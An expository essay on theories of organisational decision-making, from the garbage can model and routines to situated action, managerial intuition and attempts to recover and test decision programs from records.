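Cohen and colleagues presented their work as building on existing theories of organisational behaviour, including the one in March and Simon's *Organizations*. Each simulated participant has limited attention and follows a short decision program, which is to go to the available choice that looks nearest completion. Simon could have accepted these assumptions, but Cohen and colleagues denied that many people following such programs will together carry out a larger program that begins with a problem and ends with its solution.

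The critics later built models that suggest a compromise. *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (Bendor and Shotts, 2012) models an organisation of boundedly rational people who disagree, overlook things and make mistakes. Its short-run behaviour could be quite chaotic, but the general pattern of choices depended in fairly intuitive ways on how much people disagreed, what they paid attention to and how often they made errors. Timing created additional order in only one of the three models, and only when people's preferences already supplied some. On this view, chance affects which decisions are made in a given week, but people's goals still explain a good deal about what an organisation decides over several years.

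The garbage can model doesn't describe the warehouse clerk who reorders parts. When stock falls below the buffer, the firm's performance program supplies the occasion, the problem, the person and the solution together, so the outcome depends little on timing. The model differs from Simon's account on what happens when no program fits, for instance when no supplier makes the part any more. March and Simon expected the firm to start looking for a substitute. Cohen and colleagues would expect the shortage to come up at a meeting about something else, where an engineer who has wanted to redesign the product for years might propose doing so. The firm might approve the redesign long after people had stopped worrying about the part.

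Garbage can decisions can also happen where an organisation has a program. Universities have detailed procedures for appointing lecturers, with advertisements, shortlists, interviews and votes. These procedures ensure that somebody gets the job, but they do not determine which quarrels the committee will settle on the way. A university could tell the committee to discuss only the candidates, which is a small step towards specialised access. In the 1972 simulation, restricting access usually left fewer unsolved problems attached to choices, but problems spent longer attached to no choice at all, and decisions usually took longer. Cohen and colleagues found no structure that avoided both kinds of delay by solving problems quickly.

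## The practice view: action comes first and the decision is named later

Even in the garbage can model, an organisation makes a choice at some recognisable moment, such as the meeting that appoints a lecturer. Some researchers doubt that there is always such a moment. On the practice view, people mostly do what they know how to do and respond to what they find, and they pick out "the decision" later, when somebody asks for an explanation. Support comes from research on routines, on how people use plans, and on how organisations justify what they have done. If the view is right, a researcher who asks managers how they got from a problem to a choice may collect only these later explanations.

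### Routines

Nelson and Winter, who built their theory of the firm on routines, kept March and Simon's word "program" but dropped most of the deliberation. They started with individuals in the chapter *Skills* of their book on economic change (Nelson and Winter, 1982), defining a skill as the ability to carry out a smooth sequence of coordinated actions that usually achieves its purpose. Serving a tennis ball and judging which job candidate to hire are both skills in this sense. A skill resembles a computer program because it runs as a unit, in a fixed order, without attention to each step. A typist who can type "through" quickly has to slow down for "hguorht", although the letters are the same.

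Nelson and Winter argued that skill depends on suppressing deliberate choice. An experienced driver "chooses" every second not to let the car drift off the road, but only a learner thinks about it. The experienced driver is looking for a street sign or planning the day, and may set out for the hardware store on a Saturday morning and end up on the way to work. People can always start deliberating again, which makes them more adaptable, but deliberating takes attention and makes them hesitant and awkward.

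This disagreement is partly about words. Simon counted a typist's trained reflex as a decision, and Nelson and Winter acknowledged that March and Simon's programs contain many embedded choices. The more important difference is about what people can report. Nelson and Winter borrowed the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose example was swimming. Swimmers stay afloat partly by keeping more air in their lungs than usual, and most of them don't know this. Knowledge can be tacit because the performance is too fast to describe, because the performer doesn't know what success depends on, or because a full list of details fails to convey how they fit together. The warehouse clerk who counts the parts already on order, a step the written procedure leaves out, may have a little of this knowledge.

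Nelson and Winter treated tacitness as a matter of degree and of the effort needed to put a skill into words. They noted that in emergencies people on the ground have talked an untrained person through landing a small plane by radio. They argued that most of an organisation's programs remain unwritten because writing them down is seldom worth the trouble, not because it is impossible.

The economist Fritz Machlup had used the same facts to defend the optimisers. A driver overtaking a truck takes account of three vehicles' speeds, the distances between them and the state of the road without calculating anything. Machlup thought that a businessman deciding how many people to hire judges the situation in the same way. Nelson and Winter accepted the description but not the conclusion. They pointed out that we call drivers skilled when they drive better than other people, whereas economists call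 a choice optimal only when nothing feasible is better. A skilled person can also do the wrong thing smoothly. An American on a first drive in England may try to avoid an oncoming car by steering to the right, and a firm whose market has changed may make a similar mistake.

In Nelson and Winter's theory, routines are the skills of an organisation, and an organisation remembers them mainly by carrying them out. Its members receive messages, such as an order in the post or a half-built car arriving on the line, and know which of their own routines each message calls for. A crane operator, for example, has to know which hand signal means "down a little more". Nobody needs to understand the whole, and top managers normally ignore the details unless something goes wrong. Polanyi watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, while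 an identical machine was working in Germany. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a firm's program includes more than its manuals contain.

In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland went further and denied that routines mainly make organisations rigid. They adapted a distinction from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The ostensive aspect of a routine is the general pattern that people have in mind when they talk about "hiring" or "reordering". The performative aspect is the specific actions that particular people take at particular times and places. People use the general pattern to guide their actions and to account for them afterwards, and their actions maintain or change the pattern.

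Suppose a warehouse clerk starts telephoning the supplier about late parts before ordering more. Colleagues copy the clerk, a newcomer learns to do the same, and a year later everybody thinks of the call as part of reordering. If an auditor asks when the firm decided on this, the manager may name a date, but nobody ever chose the practice for the firm. Simon could still reply that the first clerk noticed a problem, thought of a response and found it good enough. In this example, people in the organisation make several small decisions, although the organisation itself makes none.

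The practice view shares some ideas with earlier work. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) point out that some of the scholars who likened routines to computer programs, including Nelson and Winter, also noted that routines adapt or mutate. Nelson and Winter expected mutation when a firm copies a routine into a new plant, because some employees can't teach what they do and others don't want to reveal their shortcuts. Feldman and Pentland found that everyday performance is also a source of change. They also recognised some of the effort that the comparison with driving had left out. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), which Nelson and Winter co-wrote, describes routines as often being "effortful accomplishments". A routine that runs smoothly on an ordinary day probably takes effort on a bad one.

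Feldman, Pentland, D'Adderio and Lazaric note in an introduction to the field that much of the evidence comes from ethnographic fieldwork, in which a researcher spends a long time watching people at work. This is a good way to discover actions that no manual mentions, but a poor way to find out how often such actions permanently change a routine, since a researcher can follow only a few organisations closely.

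Two findings would count against the argument from routines. The first is that newcomers who followed only a written version of a routine, compiled from interviews, did as well as experienced staff, even on difficult days. Little of the knowledge would then be tacit. The second is that, across many routines studied for years, lasting changes almost always came after somebody had compared alternatives and ordered one of them. Everyday variations would then be noise around a program that people had chosen deliberately.

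### Plans and what people do with them

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system's designers had assumed that users' actions carry out a plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the report that became her 1987 book, Suchman (1985) argued that this assumption was a poor account of human action in general. She concluded that the photocopier's insensitivity to its users' circumstances was both a resource for its designers and a basic limitation.

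Suchman opened with a contrast between two navigators, taken from the anthropologists Thomas Gladwin and Gerald Berreman. A European navigator charts a course and tries to keep to it, and if something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he changes what he does. A navigator from Truk, in the western Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. He can point to the island at any moment, but he can't describe his course. She argued that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's.

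Her target was the planning model, which she traced to Allen Newell and Simon. In this model, an actor begins in a given state and looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Researchers at Stanford Research Institute had built a robot called Shakey on this model. One program worked backwards from the goal to a plan, and another monitored its execution. The monitoring program treated each step of the plan as if the robot had actually carried it out, and added a margin of error to its estimate of Shakey's position. The robot used a camera to check where it was only when the accumulated error grew large enough.

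Suchman thought that plans cannot include everything that actions require. One of her examples was an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel gave his students. They had to write down what was said in a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood. The more precise he asked them to be, the more they had to explain, and they finally complained that the task was impossible. Suchman concluded that the students had no finished list of shared assumptions to copy out, because explaining the conversation kept producing more assumptions.

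Suchman therefore compared a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it, and she held that a plan is useful for the same reason. The warehouse's reordering program, for instance, has no rule for whether to count a box of parts that a customer has returned with a torn label, so the clerk looks in the box. Suchman also thought that people often discover what they want only when they come across it, and then describe it as their goal all along.

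Her best-known example was about canoeing. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but when it comes to the currents, she wrote in the 1987 book, "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on your skills. In *Situated Action*, Simon and the psychologist Alonso Vera found this claim very hard to reconcile with what people who do risky things say (Vera and Simon, 1993). Stunt performers, they noted, often say that nearly all the work is in the planning. An expert canoeist plans a broad path, avoids a rock when one appears, and then returns to the path. The plan also reduces the number of emergencies that call for improvisation.

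Vera and Simon argued that Suchman's idea of a plan was too rigid. Most plans, they wrote, are strategies that make each action depend on the latest information, and few are fixed sequences. A chess player who looks several moves ahead uses the analysis only to pick the next move, then analyses the position again after the opponent replies.

Vera and Simon also argued that people can act without reflection and still use symbols. By a symbol they meant a pattern, in a computer or a brain, that stands for something and that the system can compare with other patterns. A driver who follows a bend without thinking could be using a rule such as "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". The driver's eyes and brain do complicated work to recognise the curve, and moving the arms takes more work, but the rule linking the two is simple. The driver is not aware of this work, but Vera and Simon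 replied that a process can use symbols without the person being aware of it.

Vera and Simon made the same point about computer programs that other researchers had built to show that intelligent behaviour doesn't need symbols. Pengi, by Philip Agre and David Chapman, played a video game with markers such as "the-bee-I'm-chasing", which could refer to a different bee at each moment. Agre and Chapman thought this made the markers different from ordinary symbols. Vera and Simon answered that, by this reasoning, the English words "that bee" would not be symbols either, since they can also refer to different bees.

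Vera and Simon's reply works well against the claim that plans have no influence on action, but less well against Suchman's comparison of plans to maps. In a footnote, they admitted that she gave the canoeist's plan a role in preparing for the run, though they considered her discussion contradictory. They also broadened the meaning of "plan" considerably. If a plan includes rules for avoiding any obstacle and getting back on course, almost any successful run will fit it. A real test would require someone to write down the strategy before the canoeist sets off.

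In *Situated Action*, a reply to Vera and Simon, the computer scientist William Clancey (1993) rejected the assumption that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write. Programmers make up the symbols in a program to describe behaviour, but Clancey thought it did not follow that the brain stores fixed descriptions in its own language. The rule about the curving road may therefore predict what a driver does without being anywhere in the driver's head. *Situated cognition*, a later paper on the debate, grants that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the claims against them but argues that they missed an important reading of the opposing case. It finds the same puzzles in the earlier history of philosophy and psychology.

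A theory of organisations does not need to resolve the dispute about brains. An organisation's plans are often written down, so nobody doubts that they consist of symbols. The important question is how fully a plan specifies the work, and on this Suchman and Simon are closer than their quarrel suggests. March and Simon's programs also leave some of the means to the person doing the job. However, Simon expected a description of that person's own program to supply most of the missing detail, while Suchman expected every such description to leave something out as well.

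An experiment could test Suchman's view. Suppose experienced canoeists study the same rapids and are each randomly assigned one of two equally good routes. Two observers try to predict a canoeist's strokes, one knowing only the route and the other seeing only the water in front of the canoe. If the first predicts nearly as well as the second, plans determine much more of the action than Suchman allowed. In an office, the comparable finding would be that people who saw only the written procedure handled cases as well as people who saw both the procedure and the case.

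### Is a manager's intuition a kind of analysis?

A similar quarrel arose over managers. For his 1973 book on managerial work, the Canadian management scholar Henry Mintzberg watched five chief executives for a week each. Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes. He came to think that managers depend heavily on talk, hunch and judgement, and that formal analysis misses most of what good managers do. After corresponding with Simon, he published a *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977), and he has described this as when he began to question Simon's view of intuition.

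Simon gave his answer most clearly in a 1987 article on intuition and emotion in management. Good judgement, he wrote, is simply "analyses frozen into habit" and the ability to respond quickly through recognition. A manager recognises a kind of situation, much as a chess master recognises a position, and a response comes to mind. People usually don't know which features they recognised the situation by, so the answer seems to come from nowhere. Simon cited an experiment in which business students and experienced businesspeople thought aloud about the same written case. Both groups reached similar conclusions, but the experienced people identified the important features more quickly.

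This is decent evidence that experience can replace slow analysis, but it doesn't show that the fast process is a compressed version of the slow one, because two different processes can lead to the same answer. Mintzberg has also cited harder cases, such as that of Edwin Land, who said that he worked out the instant camera within an hour in 1943, after his small daughter asked why she couldn't see a photograph he had just taken. "Habit" seems the wrong word for that. Simon could reply that Land had already spent more than a decade on light-polarising films, so he knew many of the parts he was putting together. Even so, recognition better explains how an expert recalls a response that worked before than how somebody arrives at a new one.

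If intuition is recognition, as Simon argued, it should be reliable only where a manager has met many similar cases and learned how they turned out. Managers who reliably made good snap judgements in industries quite new to them would count against his view. Explicit rules drawn from one manager's past cases would weaken Mintzberg's view if they predicted the same manager's hunches about new cases.

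### Naming the decision afterwards

Starbuck's essay on organisations as action generators contains the boldest version of the practice view. He distinguished a problem-solving mode, in which people notice a problem and look for a solution, from an action-generating mode, in which they act first and then find a problem that the action can address. He thought the problem-solving mode describes only a very small percentage of what organisations do. A factory, for example, produces goods on a given morning because it has the machines, staff and budget to do so and the staff arrived expecting to, not because somebody has just found a problem.

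Starbuck argued that modern societies disapprove of acting without a reason, so organisations supply reasons. People tend to agree on something they ought to do, then choose a problem it would solve, and then work out a theory connecting the two. Starbuck read every transcript of problem-solving he could find and noticed that people seldom named their problems after anything that had gone wrong. "The cash problem", for example, can refer to any amount of cash. Such a vague label survives for years and can justify the same activity in quite different conditions.

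His example was Facit, a Swedish maker of office equipment whose managers regarded mechanical calculators as its core business. By 1970 it had 14,000 employees, and its sales and profits had more than doubled in eight years. Then customers switched to electronic calculators. Facit's top managers classified this as a "competitive threat", which they had always met by making better mechanical calculators more cheaply. As losses mounted, they closed typewriter and office furniture factories to save the ones that made mechanical calculators. After the board sold the company, its new managers found that demand for typewriters was at least three times what Facit could produce, and that a subsidiary had already designed electronic calculators. Facit recovered in less than a year.

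The Facit case is good evidence that an organisation's programs can stop its managers from seeing what is happening, which fits March and Simon's account. It is weaker evidence that managers invent problems after they act, because the competition was real and the managers believed they were responding to it. Starbuck also did not count how many sequences of activity began with a problem, so his "very small percentage" is an informed guess.

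Cohen and colleagues had also separated problems from choices in their garbage can model. Starbuck objected that they relied on the participants to say when a decision had occurred, but judged for themselves whether it had solved a problem. He said participants usually think a decision will solve the problem, because they have shaped the problem to fit the decision.

One of Garfinkel's experiments, which Suchman also describes, shows how readily people do this kind of shaping. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor in fact answered at random. The students found consistent advice in the answers. When one answer contradicted another, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had a deeper purpose. An outsider reading an organisation's files could make the same mistake and find a policy in unrelated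 choices. The experiment shows that people can see a decision-maker where there is none, but not how often they do so in organisations.

Intel's change from memory chips to microprocessors is a more natural case. Meyer and Werner (2024), in *Making Choices Rational*, cite Robert Burgelman's finding that the company's strategy had changed long before its managers formally decided to change it. Intel had a rule that gave factory capacity to the products with the highest margins, and as margins on memory chips fell, the rule kept moving capacity to microprocessors. In their formal decision, the managers largely recognised this shift. But the rule was itself a program that somebody had written and others carried out, so Simon's theory explains the case quite well if we treat the adoption of the rule as the decision.

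Mintzberg and his colleague James Waters drew a more radical lesson from cases like this. In their 1990 article "Does Decision Get in the Way?", they argued that a decision is supposed to be a commitment to act, but researchers can seldom observe the commitment. They observe the action and infer that somebody must have decided on it. Mintzberg liked to tell of a large European car company whose top managers hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to launch a major new model. Perhaps somebody had, or perhaps one person drew a speculative design, another took it up, and after thousands of small steps there was a car. Mintzberg and Waters proposed studying patterns of action directly and leaving open whether a decision came first.

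The journal published replies by Andrew Pettigrew and Richard Butler. Pettigrew wanted researchers to study choices as parts of longer processes of change, in their historical setting. Butler defended research on decisions but accepted that people can misuse it. It does seem rash to abandon the concept of a decision. Without it, a researcher cannot describe the difference between a company that considered closing a factory and kept it open, and a company that never thought about it. Their actions are identical, but they will probably behave differently when the next loss arrives. Mintzberg and Waters had a stronger case about method, and the same worry persists in management research. Cristofaro and Randolph-Seng (2026) complain in *The practice of making decisions* that scholars often analyse decisions after the fact, with a clarity that the managers never had.

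### Luhmann: a decision exists once somebody communicates it

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann kept Simon's vocabulary but changed what it referred to. He took over the idea of decision premises and divided those an organisation can decide on into three types: its programs, its channels of communication, and the people it appoints. He separated programs that give rules from programs that set goals, much as March and Simon had. He also took over uncertainty absorption, their term for passing on a conclusion without the evidence. In Luhmann's theory, every decision absorbs uncertainty for the next one, and an organisation consists of the resulting chain of decisions.

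For Simon, a decision takes place largely in somebody's thinking, even if other people supply most of the premises. Luhmann located it in communication. When the clerk sends off an order for 200 parts, the supplier and the accounts department learn from it that the firm has chosen 200 and, by implication, rejected other quantities. They act on this, whatever the clerk was thinking. If the clerk considers ordering 300 but tells nobody, the organisation has not made a decision.

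A communicated decision always points to the options it rejected, which prompts people to ask why. Meyer and Werner explain that, for Luhmann, rationality enters at this point, to justify a choice the organisation has already made. They also describe the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson's view that a decision may serve mainly to strengthen people's willingness to act. A manager who wants support for a plan can present it beside one clearly inferior alternative. Everyone knows which plan will win, so the comparison is useless as analysis, but it may get people to commit to the plan.

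Luhmann's definition is practical because it lets researchers look for decisions in letters and minutes without guessing at people's thoughts. Observations can't refute a definition, but they could show that this one is a poor guide if researchers often needed to know what people had privately weighed up in order to predict what the organisation did next. For example, a manager might silently rule out a supplier and then find reasons to buy elsewhere for years.

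### Did Simon's idea create what it describes?

Meyer and Werner argue that organisation theory and artificial intelligence both adopted a notion common in Western societies, that a decision is a calculated choice between alternatives. Simon is their main example because he helped to found both fields. The two fields then influenced how managers and engineers understand decisions, and they come together again in software that promises to help organisations decide. Meyer and Werner call this an elective affinity, Max Weber's term for a close relationship between social phenomena that need not have come about. They also call it performative, meaning a theory can help to bring about the behaviour it describes.

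Meyer and Werner support this with advertisements for AI products, management research, and case studies. One advertisement blames bad business decisions on human emotions and biases, and offers data analysis as the remedy. In a study of a car manufacturer, project leaders expected individual workers to act quickly on an AI system's maintenance warnings, but the workers had to coordinate with others first, which often delayed them. They conclude that the old picture of deciding has survived even though most AI systems no longer use explicit rules, as Simon's did.

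The resemblance is real, but they make Simon seem more conventional than he was. They attribute to him the views that individuals make an organisation's decisions and that efficiency and optimisation are the main criteria. His account of composite decisions contradicts the first view, and satisficing is hard to reconcile with the second. The advertisements owe more to the economists' maximiser than to Simon. The resemblance also can't show that Simon influenced the advertisers, who could have picked up the same ideas from economics or from ordinary business talk. Their argument still gives researchers a reason to be cautious, because managers who have learned to describe their work as a series of decisions will report decisions in interviews whether or not they made any.

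To test the view that decisions are named afterwards, researchers therefore need evidence from before the action. They could collect messages, drafts and minutes as the work goes on, and ask people at intervals what problem they are dealing with and which options they are considering. It would count against Starbuck if, in most of a fair sample of cases, people had stated the problem and compared options before they committed money or staff, and their later accounts matched. An experiment that changed the reasons for an activity would give stronger evidence. A company could tell half of its branches, chosen at random, that the problem behind the activity has disappeared, and leave their staff, budgets and equipment as they were. If those branches soon stopped the activity and the others carried on, the problem had helped to keep the activity going and had not only been used to justify it.

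## Can a decision program be recovered from the record and tested?

Decades ago, researchers trying to write down other people's decision programs were already collecting evidence from before the action. In his Nobel lecture, Simon described the usual method as "anthropological" field study, in which a researcher asks people in an organisation how they make some kind of decision and then watches them make a few. He admitted that such studies were slow and expensive, that their methods were primitive, and that researchers struggled to get close enough to the decisions. Few people have done this work, but some of them also checked whether their programs could predict choices.

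### From a record to a program

The work usually goes like this:

1. The researcher collects a record of past decisions, which may include documents, notes on meetings, interviews, and transcripts of people thinking aloud as they decide.
2. The researcher codes the record, noting what information the person looked at, what test it had to pass, and what the person did next.
3. The researcher writes rules that would produce the same steps, and goes back to the person to fill the gaps.
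4. The researcher runs the rules on cases that played no part in writing them, and compares the results with what the person chose.

Suppose an investor going through a list of companies says that one has paid a steady dividend but hasn't grown for years, then moves on to the next. The researcher codes this as a dividend test, which the company passed, followed by a growth test, which it failed. These two tests make a small program, but it still lacks the growth rate a company needs to pass. If the investor has rejected companies growing at 2 and 3 per cent and accepted one growing at 5, the minimum is above 3 and no higher than 5. The researcher could narrow the range by seeing whether the investor accepts a company growing at 4 per cent.

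Each kind of record has its own gaps. A manual describes how people are supposed to work, but they may work quite differently, like the warehouse clerk who counts parts already on order. Meeting notes include only what people were willing to say in front of each other. A think-aloud transcript shows the order in which somebody considered things, but it covers only one person.

The last step makes the program a theory in Newell, Shaw and Simon's sense, because the program can then be wrong. A researcher who writes one rule for each past case will reproduce those cases perfectly but won't be able to predict new ones.

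### Can people report how they decide?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a 1977 article that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 12 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far left and 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right. The shoppers gave reasons such as the knit or the weave, and none mentioned position. When the experimenters asked about position, almost all denied that it could have affected them.

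Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their choices, they mostly apply common beliefs about what causes such choices. As evidence, they showed that outsiders who had only heard an experiment described often gave the same explanations as its participants. If they are right, an interview with a manager may reveal little more than what managers generally believe about managing.

Anders Ericsson and Simon replied in a 1980 article and later in a book on protocol analysis, the name for the study of think-aloud transcripts. They held that people can report the information they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, but not the mechanism that brought it there. They therefore trusted verbal reports only under certain conditions:

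- The person speaks while doing the task, or immediately after a short one.
- The person says whatever comes to mind and does not try to explain it.
- The questions are about this occasion, not about how the person usually decides.
- The task takes some thought, since well-practised steps run without passing through attention.

The shoppers choosing stockings met almost none of these conditions. They had to explain their choice after making it, and they could not have noticed the effect of position because it appeared only when the experimenters added up the choices of 52 people. On this reading, Nisbett and Wilson had shown that people are bad at answering "why" questions, a conclusion Ericsson and Simon accepted.

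A later meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) supports the distinction. Across 94 studies, people who simply thought aloud performed about as well as people who worked in silence, although they took longer. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent ones, so being asked to explain had changed how they did the task.

Even a good transcript leaves out influences that the person never noticed, such as which supplier's brochure lay on top of the pile. This matters less for a decision program than for the person's own explanation. A rule to start at the left and prefer the last of several equally good options would predict shoppers' choices of stockings quite well, and a researcher could write it even if no shopper was aware of it. The researcher needs to watch where people look as well as listen to them.

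Watching is also better for finding out when people stop. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports seven studies with over 2,000 participants. In a typical one, some participants went through the information piece by piece and stopped once they had made up their minds. Others saw a sample and predicted how many pieces they would need. The predictions were too high. A buyer who tells an interviewer that she normally compares six suppliers may honestly believe it and still stop at three. (The same doubt about self-reports arises when an AI model writes out its reasoning.)

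### A company and an investment officer

In *Observation of a Business Decision*, a preliminary report, Cyert, Simon and Trow (1956) followed one company as it considered whether to use electronic data processing. They wanted to find out what a realistic theory of such decisions would have to include. The company had to search for alternatives and their consequences, as Simon's theory would suggest, and Cyert and colleagues added that an organisation often has to look for the problem as well.

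The study covered one case, and the researchers made no prediction that could have failed. It shows that Simon's vocabulary can describe a large, unfamiliar decision, but not that another vocabulary would have described it less well.

In *Portfolio Selection: A Simulation of Trust Investment* (1962), Geoffrey Clarkson, working at Carnegie, studied an officer in a bank's trust department who invested money for individual clients. Clarkson interviewed him, had him think aloud while choosing investments, and turned the transcripts into a computer program. The program used information about the client to choose whether an account should aim mainly for growth or for income. It then went through a list of suitable shares, industry by industry, and tested each company against standards that depended on that aim. It bought shares in the companies that passed until the money ran out.

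Clarkson tested the program on four accounts that the officer invested in 1960. The officer made 29 selections, counting a company once for each account he put it in, and the program made 24 of the same selections. For a growth account, it matched his choices on four companies out of five.

How impressive this is depends on how well a simpler rule would have done. If each account needed seven companies and the officer's list had 80 names, picking at random would match him on 7 × 7/80, or about 0.6 companies per account, which is two or three in all. Clarkson's program did better than cruder ones that left part of the selection to chance, but that is a weak test. If the officer liked the same dozen companies for most of his clients, a list of his favourites would also have predicted a good many of the 29. Clarkson also argued that his program's steps resembled the transcripts, a comparison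 that can't be made with a list of favourites.

The test also covered one officer, four accounts and one year. It gave Clarkson good evidence that a researcher could recover this officer's program, but very little evidence about whether other trust officers used a similar one.

### A department store's prices

Richard Cyert and March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), had many more cases. They studied how a department of a large store set its prices, and found that the buyer used different rules for new goods, special sales, and goods that hadn't sold. For ordinary new goods, the rule was to divide the cost by 0.6 and round to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $5.50 would come to $9.17, so its price would be $8.95.

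They then compared the rules' predictions with prices the store had charged, and counted a prediction as correct only if it was right to the cent.

| Type of price | Cases | Correct predictions | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal price of new goods | 197 | 188 | 95% |
| Sale price | 58 | 56 | 97% |
| Markdown on unsold goods | 159 | 140 | 88% |

These are the best results in this literature. Even with only ten equally common prices in a department, a guess would be right just 10 per cent of the time. But the researchers had chosen a decision that was easy to predict. The buyer priced many similar items, knew the rule and could state it, so the test mainly confirmed that people in the store did what they said they did. The hit rate was lowest for markdowns, where the buyer probably had more to consider, such as how many items remained and how late in the season it was.

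Pricing is harder when a firm has to watch its rivals. Howard and Morgenroth (1968), in *Information Processing Model of Executive Decision*, modelled a pricing decision in a market with a few large sellers whose products differ somewhat. Their program was a flow chart of questions with two possible answers, each leading to another question or an action. They compared both its output and its process with reality. Checking the process is important because a model that left the price unchanged on most days could usually be right, even if it took no account of what competitors were doing.

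### Job seekers

People choose a career far less often than stores price goods. In *Introduction to a Study of Decision Making* (1966), Peer Soelberg of MIT set out to study choices that are rare, important to the chooser and without a ready procedure. He expected people to deliberate more over important choices, which would make their thinking easier to observe. He doubted that a laboratory could reproduce such choices.

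He planned to observe a few sophisticated decision makers in detail, build a model from those observations, and test it on more people in the field. He tested it on business students at MIT, interviewing them repeatedly as they looked for their first jobs after graduating. In a 1967 article he reported that he had correctly identified 87 per cent of the jobs they took, weeks before they said they had decided.

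Unlike Simon's satisficer, Soelberg's students considered several jobs at once and often went on looking after they had found an acceptable one. By then, Soelberg thought, they usually had a favourite without admitting it. They spent the remaining time comparing it with one other job, and announced a decision only after they had arrived at criteria by which the favourite was better.

The 87 per cent is less remarkable than it sounds, because a random guess would be right between a third and half of the time for a student with two or three offers. The early favourite may also be the best job, in which case a rational student would prefer it early and choose it later. To show that students compared offers to confirm a favourite, a researcher needs evidence that the favourite changed how they read new information. The University of Florida's *Trying to choose which job you should take* (2022)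 describes more recent research by Brian Swider on applicants whose initial preferences influenced both how they read later information and which job they chose. Swider thinks that knowing about the effect reduces it only slightly.

Power and Aldag (1985), in *Soelberg's Job Search and Choice Model*, interpreted the model as a sequence of four phases and found deficiencies in earlier tests of it. Correctly predicting which job somebody takes supports the claim that they had a favourite, but showing that the phases came in Soelberg's order requires a record of each phase as it happens.

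### Predicting fund managers without readable rules

All of these programs had rules that a person could read. By 2026, researchers could predict professional decisions on a far larger scale without writing any rules. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) used more than five million records of the shareholdings of 1,706 actively managed American share funds between 1990 and 2023. For each share a fund held, they tried to predict whether the manager would buy more, sell some or do nothing in the next quarter.

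A change of less than 1 per cent in a holding counted as doing nothing, so a manager with 10,000 shares who bought another 50 was counted as holding, while one who bought another 150 was counted as buying. The inputs included the fund's past returns, the money flowing in or out of it, its earlier holdings of the share, the size and past performance of each company, interest rates, and what similar funds had been doing.

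The prediction came from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes the quarters in order and keeps a running summary. Adjustable weights determine how much of the old summary to drop and how much new information to add. Cohen, Lu and Nguyen took stretches of 28 quarters, trained the network on the first 20 and tested it on the last eight, so the training data never included the period being predicted.

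The network was right 71 per cent of the time on average, compared with 52 per cent for a rule that always predicted the manager's most common action in the training period. Accuracy was below 50 per cent for 44 per cent of managers with the rule and 11 per cent with the network.

Two details of the method affect what the 71 per cent means. Some funds reported their holdings only every six months, and the researchers filled the gaps by carrying the last known figure forward. For these funds, every other quarter may show no change only because there was no report, and a network could learn that pattern. This is unlikely to explain much of the result, since American funds have had to report quarterly since 2004 and accuracy rose slightly towards the end of the period. More importantly, the score covers only shares that a fund had held throughout the preceding eight quarters, so the network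 never had to predict which new company a manager would choose. Clarkson's program did, and choosing new companies is the part of the job in which an investor searches for alternatives.

Cohen, Lu and Nguyen call the predictable part of a manager's trading routine and the rest non-routine. But a manager who thinks hard every quarter can still be predictable, because similar conditions keep leading to the same sensible conclusion, while one who picks shares at random is unpredictable without thinking at all. Their results are evidence against random picking as the general explanation for unpredictability, since the least predictable managers beat the most predictable by a total of 0.79 per cent over the following year. Managers were less predictable when they had more of their own money in the fund, and more predictable when they had been in the job longer or ran several funds. This is consistent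 with busy, experienced managers relying on stored programs, though it doesn't show what is in the programs.

The network's weights don't help with that. A researcher could vary one input, such as the money flowing out of a fund, and see whether the prediction changes from hold to sell. That would show what the network responds to, but the manager may be responding to something else that usually accompanies an outflow, such as a call from an anxious client.

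Psychologists faced this problem long before such networks existed. They call a model paramorphic if it reproduces someone's judgements but isn't meant to reproduce the steps behind them. Montgomery and Wittink, in *Models of Job Preference for Stanford MBA's '78*, used such a model to predict which jobs business students would choose. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes a forecasting method that infers an expert's rules from the expert's forecasts, typically by fitting an equation that links the forecasts to the information the expert had. He argues that this can identify the expert's biases and show how the best experts make their predictions. The equation may show that a forecaster gives too much weight to last month's sales, but not whether the forecaster starts with last month's sales and adjusts, or considers everything at once and is careless with the rest.

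### Why several programs fit the same choices

Suppose a manager scores possible suppliers from 0 to 10 on quality and on price, where 10 is best, and then accepts or rejects each one. A researcher has four past decisions and three programs that might explain them.

| Supplier's scores (quality, price) | Accept if both are at least 5 | Accept if the total is at least 11 | Accept if quality is at least 6 |
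| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 7 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 6, 6 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 3, 4 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5, 2 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 9, 3 (new) | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 5, 7 (new) | Accept | Accept | Reject |

All three programs match the decisions made on the four past suppliers. One is a satisficer with a separate minimum for each goal, one trades quality against price as an economist would expect, and one ignores price. Two well-chosen new suppliers are enough to tell them apart, but more cases like the first four would never do so, however many the researcher collected. Even a very high hit rate on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence about process, and an experimenter who can invent cases has an advantage over an observer who has to wait for them.

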